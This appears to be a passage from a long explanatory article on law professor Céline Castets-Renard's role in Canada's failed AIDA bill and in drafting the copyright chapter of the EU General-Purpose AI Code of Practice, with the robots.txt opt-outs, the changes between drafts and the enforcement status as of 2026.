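She had several reasons to doubt it here. The AI Act ran to some 250 pages by her count, and AIDA was far less complex. Canada had to divide the work between its federal and provincial governments and stay compatible with the United States, where President Biden's executive order of October 2023 emphasized security more. Even where the Canadian and European texts matched, they could have had a common source. Both came to define an AI system by its ability to infer results, such as predictions or decisions,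 from data. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definition dates from 2019, and the American standards agency did the same.

Michael Geist, another law professor at the University of Ottawa, sees much more imitation. Geist (2026), in *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, told a parliamentary committee that C-27 was a rushed bill that "largely mirrored the EU approach". Castets-Renard had conceded part of this herself, finding the seven high-impact areas extremely similar to European law. Bradford's theory also holds that companies everywhere adopt EU rules because they want to sell in Europe. Castets-Renard reasoned similarly in Parliament, where she told the committee that checks before sale were economically necessary for Canadian firms because other countries would have them. She ended her talk by calling the Brussels effect "limited", which fits her evidence better than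 her opening dismissal.

### Amend the bill or start again

Castets-Renard made her case in public from September 2023 to April 2024, starting with her two articles with Hulin in Policy Options' five-part series *How to legislate on artificial intelligence*. In another article in the series, Jennifer Quaid, a competition law specialist and vice-dean in Castets-Renard's section at Ottawa, argued that waiting was riskier than acting too quickly. Quebec was considering its own law at the time. Its innovation council held a consultation on AI in 2023 and recommended a provincial framework law in February 2024.

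On 5 December 2023, Quaid and Castets-Renard appeared together before the House of Commons industry committee, to which they had also sent a written brief based on the minister's amendments. They already worked together on a federally funded project about AI governance in Canada, led by Castets-Renard. Quaid spoke first, mostly about enforcement (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #101 for Industry, Science and Technology*). She wanted companies to report to the regulator at regular intervals instead of only when asked, and she wanted an independent agency like Canada's Competition Bureau. She particularly feared "structural immunity", in which a company could never be convicted because nobody could find out who in it had decided what.

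Castets-Renard then argued that AI was spreading without specific controls, as the release of ChatGPT had shown. Canada had spent years investing in AI research, and she thought a clear law would protect that investment by giving companies legal certainty. She praised the amendments, including their separate treatment of general-purpose AI, and asked for the bans and the wider scope described above. When a committee member asked whether to proceed with the bill, Quaid answered for herself and Castets-Renard that it was better to proceed.

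Other witnesses that day were not persuaded. Jean-François Gagné, who had founded the Canadian company Element AI and advised the European Commission on AI, told the House of Commons committee not to proceed with the bill in its current form. He wanted precise rules for each industry and feared that vague ones would send investment elsewhere. Castets-Renard replied that the amendments limited the high-impact rules to seven areas, and that general principles could coexist with rules for each sector. Erica Ifill, a journalist, objected that the government had drafted AIDA without public consultation and that the act recognised harm only to individuals, when AI can disadvantage whole communities. She wanted AIDA to be a separate bill.

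Civil society groups went further. OpenMedia's *Formal request to send AIDA back for full public consultation and redrafting* (2023), a joint letter sent nine days after the hearing, asked the committee to have the bill redrafted, and not by the industry department alone. ICLMG's *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024), sent to the minister the following April, said the signatories' concerns had only grown. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, recommended in testimony published on openparliament.ca that Parliament take AIDA out of C-27 and improve it separately. Shee, an executive at an AI company, instead wanted the act passed with significant changes, because it ignored the collection and labelling of data.

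Castets-Renard agreed with many of the critics about what was wrong with the bill. The Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, asked in its *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* for the law to prohibit some uses, cover public institutions and recognize harm to groups, and she wanted all three. She also acknowledged the complaints about consultation. She differed from those who wanted a new bill mainly over whether Parliament could fix this one in time. She and Hulin expected the detailed rules to take at least two years after AIDA passed, so starting again would have delayed any real protection until towards the end of the decade.

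That was a reasonable calculation, but it depended on improvements that might never have come. A committee can tighten a definition or add a list, but it normally can't widen a bill beyond its original scope, as extending AIDA to federal departments might have done. A government that already had its AI law would also have had less reason to return to the subject. Still, the critics needed the government to come back with something better, and they couldn't ensure that it would.

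The committee was still working on C-27 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025. This ended the parliamentary session, so the whole bill lapsed, including AIDA.

### Canadian AI law in late 2026

Ottawa has since turned to narrower measures. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that in June 2026 the government published a new AI strategy and introduced two bills, one that would make social media platforms keep out children under 16 and another that would reform privacy law. Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* describes federal proposals to reduce harmful content from chatbots and require protocols for users at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, though safety advocates wanted more. Canada has also joined an international declaration on AI safety, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration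 but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* questions what it can achieve.

Geist argues that reviving C-27 under another name would repeat a mistake and could make Canada less competitive. He points out that even France has backed away from the AI Act, and that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, then due to start in August 2026. He accepts that risk-based analysis may still have a place in future rules. He also objects to the narrower approach, at least where it means adding chatbots to a law on online harms.

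The provinces are introducing some AI rules of their own. In November 2026, Saskatchewan introduced what it calls Canada's first legislative framework for deceptive AI. The bill would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*).

The rules for the recruitment tool now depend on the province. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 staff that use AI to screen applicants have had to say so in public job adverts. In Quebec, a company that rejects an applicant through a fully automated decision must tell her so and give the reasons on request. Both rules help applicants understand what happened to them, but neither makes the seller test the software for bias beforehand, which is the duty Castets-Renard most wanted.

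## Copyright duties for general-purpose AI: her part in the EU Code of Practice

In autumn 2024 the European Commission appointed Castets-Renard vice-chair for copyright in one of the four working groups that drafted the Code of Practice, which is guidance for the EU's AI Act. Alexander Peukert, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, was the group's co-chair for copyright. She had already advised the Commission through its Observatory on the Online Platform Economy, which studied how marketplaces, search engines and other platforms treat the businesses that depend on them. The University of Ottawa announced her appointment to the working group in *A new era of AI governance* and expected the code to be ready in April 2025, but it was not ready until July.

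### Who wrote the code and who approved it

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. The Commission made them responsible for combining the participants' comments into a text. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, rightsholders, academics and civil society groups, attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024. They could comment in meetings or in writing, and the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports 354 written submissions on the first draft. AI companies also had separate workshops with the chairs because the code was addressed to them.

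The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, made the final decision on whether the code was adequate, and confirmed that it was.

The cover of the copyright chapter lists Peukert and Castets-Renard. The chapter does not distinguish her contribution from his, so crediting her with a particular clause would be a mistake.

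### The legal duty

Training a model normally involves copying huge numbers of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. To do this in the EU, a company needs either permission or a legal exception. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive provides an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It covers works that the company can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved them "in an appropriate manner", such as by "machine-readable means" for material on the open web. If the rightsholder has made this reservation, often called an opt-out, the company needs permission, although a separate exception still lets research organisations mine the work for scientific research.

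The AI Act leaves these rules unchanged but adds a duty. Under Article 53(1)(c), a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations of rights. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from this duty. Article 53(1)(d) also requires companies to publish a summary of their training data.

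This is close to what Castets-Renard had meant by accountability. Under the AI Act, a regulator can require a company to show how it avoids unlawful copying. Without the Act, a publisher would have to find out that the company had copied its articles and then prove it in court. According to the Act's preamble, the duty applies wherever the training takes place. This matters because copyright is territorial, so a European publisher can't easily use EU copyright law against copying on a server in Virginia.

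The Act does not specify which reservations are "appropriate". The term is an open notion of the kind she had studied for her doctorate, and only the courts can settle its meaning. The code had to set out what companies should do in the meantime.

### The five measures

A company that signs the code makes five sets of commitments about copyright. The final version, which Peukert and Castets-Renard, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, presented in July 2025, was firmer in several places than the draft of four months earlier:

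| Measure | Final text, July 2025 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Policy | Set out the copyright policy in one document, follow it and assign responsibility for it | Much the same |
| 1.2 Lawful access | Respect paywalls and exclude websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers | Respect paywalls and make "reasonable efforts" to exclude piracy sites |
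| 1.3 Reservations | Obey robots.txt and other recognised protocols, and publish information about crawlers | Obey robots.txt, with "best efforts" for other protocols and "reasonable measures" on information |
| 1.4 Outputs | Use proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material | Make "reasonable efforts" to limit memorisation that leads to repeated infringement |
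| 1.5 Complaints | Name a contact and deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time | Name a contact and accept complaints |

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Robots.txt is a plain text file that lists the parts of a website crawlers may not visit. It dates from the 1990s, when its main purpose was to manage search engines.

Under measure 1.4, companies also have to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service. Makers of open-source models only have to warn users, because an open-source licence can't contain such a ban.

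The complaints procedure has the same weakness that Castets-Renard had found in the GDPR's treatment of a refused loan. A photographer can complain to the company, which has to respond properly but still judges its own conduct. A photographer who disagrees with the answer has to go to court or hope that the AI Office looks into it.

### Two news sites

Take two invented newspapers, the *Courier* and the *Gazette*, that both publish free articles online and don't want AI companies to train on them.

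The *Courier* uses a robots.txt file to block crawlers that collect training data from its whole site while letting search engines in. The file lists the blocked crawlers by name, and signatories' crawlers must obey it. Signatories must also publish the information the *Courier* needs to name their crawlers and offer automatic notice of changes, but the *Courier* has to keep its list up to date. The file protects only the *Courier*'s own web address, so a crawler can still collect an article from another site that republishes it without a similar file.

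The *Gazette* has no robots.txt file. Its terms of use, written in ordinary English, forbid anyone to mine its articles. A signatory's crawler can copy the whole site without breaking measure 1.3, because a sentence in the terms is neither a robots.txt instruction nor another protocol accepted under the code.

The company may still have broken the law. Measure 1.3 preserves the right to reserve works in any appropriate manner, and the chapter's recitals state that following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law. The *Gazette* could sue, and the case would probably depend on whether a sentence is "machine-readable". Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025) notes that a German court had read the term broadly enough to include natural language. This was Hamburg's regional court, ruling in 2024 on a photographer's case against LAION, a non-profit that compiled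 a dataset of images for AI training. In December 2025, the appeal court did not accept that such a sentence had been machine-readable with 2021 technology. That reasoning will be less useful to companies that copied sites later, since a firm selling a capable language model would struggle to argue that software can't understand "no data mining".

The *Gazette* can avoid the problem by adding a robots.txt file, which takes a few minutes, but a musician whose songs are on a streaming service can't, because the service controls the file. This difference caused much of the argument over the drafts.

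### What changed between the drafts

In the second and third drafts, companies promised to obey robots.txt but only to make their best efforts to respect other kinds of reservation, such as information embedded in an image or music file. According to COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Peukert defended this by saying that companies could fully commit only to robots.txt because it was the only technical solution in large-scale use. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain and wider access to culture, wanted a full commitment to any standard that might emerge later, as did rightsholders, who usually disagree with COMMUNIA. Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, publicly opposed the third draft, partly because it made creators depend on robots.txt.

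The chairs changed their position on this point. In the final text, companies promise to comply with other machine-readable protocols if a European or international standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed the change. But the promise does little for the musician until somebody adopts or agrees on a protocol that suits music.

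The duties on third-party datasets, by contrast, became lighter over the course of drafting. Companies often train on material that someone else has collected, which rules for their own crawlers don't cover. The first draft required reasonable copyright checks before a company signed a contract for a dataset, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Has Been Released* (2024). The second draft had separate checks for private and public datasets. The third, which Peukert and Castets-Renard put forward in March 2025 (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), asked only for reasonable efforts to learn whether the original crawler had obeyed robots.txt, for example by looking at the supplier's website. It expressly did not require checks of individual works.

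The final text has no such commitment, only a statement that copyright law continues to apply to material that third parties have crawled. COMMUNIA reports that the chair attributed the deletion to criticism from every category of stakeholder. That criticism doesn't quite justify the deletion, because the March version already required very little. Removing it left the biggest gap in the chapter, since a company can keep every promise about its own crawlers and still train on a dataset whose compiler ignored the *Courier*'s file.

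The rules on outputs changed in almost every draft. At first, companies would have had to pass copyright duties on to the businesses that built products with their models. COMMUNIA thought this would force those businesses to filter outputs, which could block lawful parody and quotation. Castets-Renard had described a similar danger in her work on social media filters. The second draft dealt with "overfitting", in which a model learns its training examples too closely, and the third with "memorisation". The chair then had doubts about "memorisation" too, because it is a technical term with no legal definition. Under the final version, companies need safeguards only against outputs that reproduce training material "in an infringing manner", which leaves room for lawful copying.

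### The limits of a code

Many rightsholders thought the chairs were conceding too much. In a letter included in Magazine Media's *Joint letters*, a coalition of creators and rightsholders told the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that the second draft "moves further away from meeting the objectives of the Act" on transparency and copyright. They also complained that it did not fairly reflect comments the co-chairs themselves had acknowledged. The French Senate's European affairs committee adopted the *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) on 14 May, between the third draft and the final text. The opinion cites the copyright directive among its legal grounds.

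The chairs answer in the recitals that the code can't change copyright law, whose interpretation is up to national courts and ultimately the EU's Court of Justice. The code therefore could not require companies to get permission where the mining exception applies, or excuse them from getting it where the exception doesn't.

COMMUNIA had used the same argument against the chairs. The directive allows the mining of "lawfully accessible" works, but the second draft only asked for a promise to make reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure lawful access. Rightsholders thought this lowered the standard. COMMUNIA thought it could raise the standard, and that a code should not redefine the term at all. The later drafts replaced the promise with concrete rules about paywalls and piracy sites.

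The argument about legal limits is sound, but it doesn't explain every choice, since asking a dataset supplier how it collected its material would not have changed copyright law.

COMMUNIA also claimed that the final code had dropped all commitments to public disclosure. In fact, measure 1.3 requires companies to publish information about their crawlers, whereas the March draft had offered publication only as an example. The claim is correct for the copyright policy, since the code only encourages companies to publish a summary of it.

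Castets-Renard has said little in public about these compromises. Chaire IA's *Professor Céline Castets-Renard appointed vice-chair* (2025), on her Ottawa chair's website, linked to a presentation of the second draft. She and Peukert also signed a short note introducing the third draft, which they said kept the core of the earlier ones but was simpler and clearer. In the note they explain how they rearranged the measures, but they do not answer the critics, and she does not give a view of her own. Her earlier writing suggests that she would not have wanted a voluntary code by itself, since she had found self-regulation too weak. A binding duty backs this code, which makes it easier to reconcile with her position.

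### The code since July 2025

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

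A company that refuses to sign the code still has a copyright duty and has to show by other means that its copyright policy is adequate. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) confirms that the AI Office supervises every provider, whether or not it has signed.

For the first year, the AI Office could not impose penalties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including their copyright policies, would start on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's early information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were about safety incidents, not copyright, according to Uuk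 (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. They discussed measures 1.4 and 1.5 in March 2026. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a meeting on 17 July at which the AI Office went through the duty to publish information about crawlers.

Talks on other ways to reserve rights have gone badly. The Commission opened a consultation in December 2025 and planned to publish a list of agreed protocols, which it would review at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). The first workshop, in June 2026, ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on the blog of the technology trade association CCIA, argues that none of the seven candidate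 protocols is suitable. It objects most to labels inside files, because people can alter them and websites routinely strip them. It also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops. CCIA has an obvious interest in fewer opt-outs, but stripped labels are a real difficulty for photographers and musicians.

*Key Issues* (2026), by Creative Commons, the organisation behind the well-known open licences, agreed in October that there was still no accepted standard, and said that crawlers did not respect even robots.txt. It proposed an EU register of opt-outs. The Commission has been studying a similar register that would recognise a work by its digital fingerprint, so that an opt-out could apply to a song wherever someone posted it.

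Robots.txt may soon become more useful. At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a new instruction with which a site can refuse AI training by all crawlers at once. The *Courier* could then replace its list of names with a few lines. Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that drafting the EU code partly prompted the wider effort to standardise such preferences. This is probably the code's clearest influence outside Brussels so far, although the new instruction is one engineer's proposal and no standards body has adopted it. The instruction also covers only training, so it would not affect a chatbot that looks up the *Courier*'s article and summarises it for a reader.

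Such summaries are the main issue in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI copyright case to reach the Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher sued over answers from Google's Gemini chatbot, and the national court also asked whether the mining exception covers training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, treated the training questions as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that the Advocate General urged the court not to answer them. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, but if they follow it, they will leave open whether Article 4 covers training.

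In March 2026 the European Parliament called the existing copyright framework insufficient for generative AI. The Commission replied that it was reviewing the copyright directive, including the text and data mining exception, and that it intended the code to be updated in light of experience. By autumn 2026 it had not replaced the July 2025 copyright chapter.
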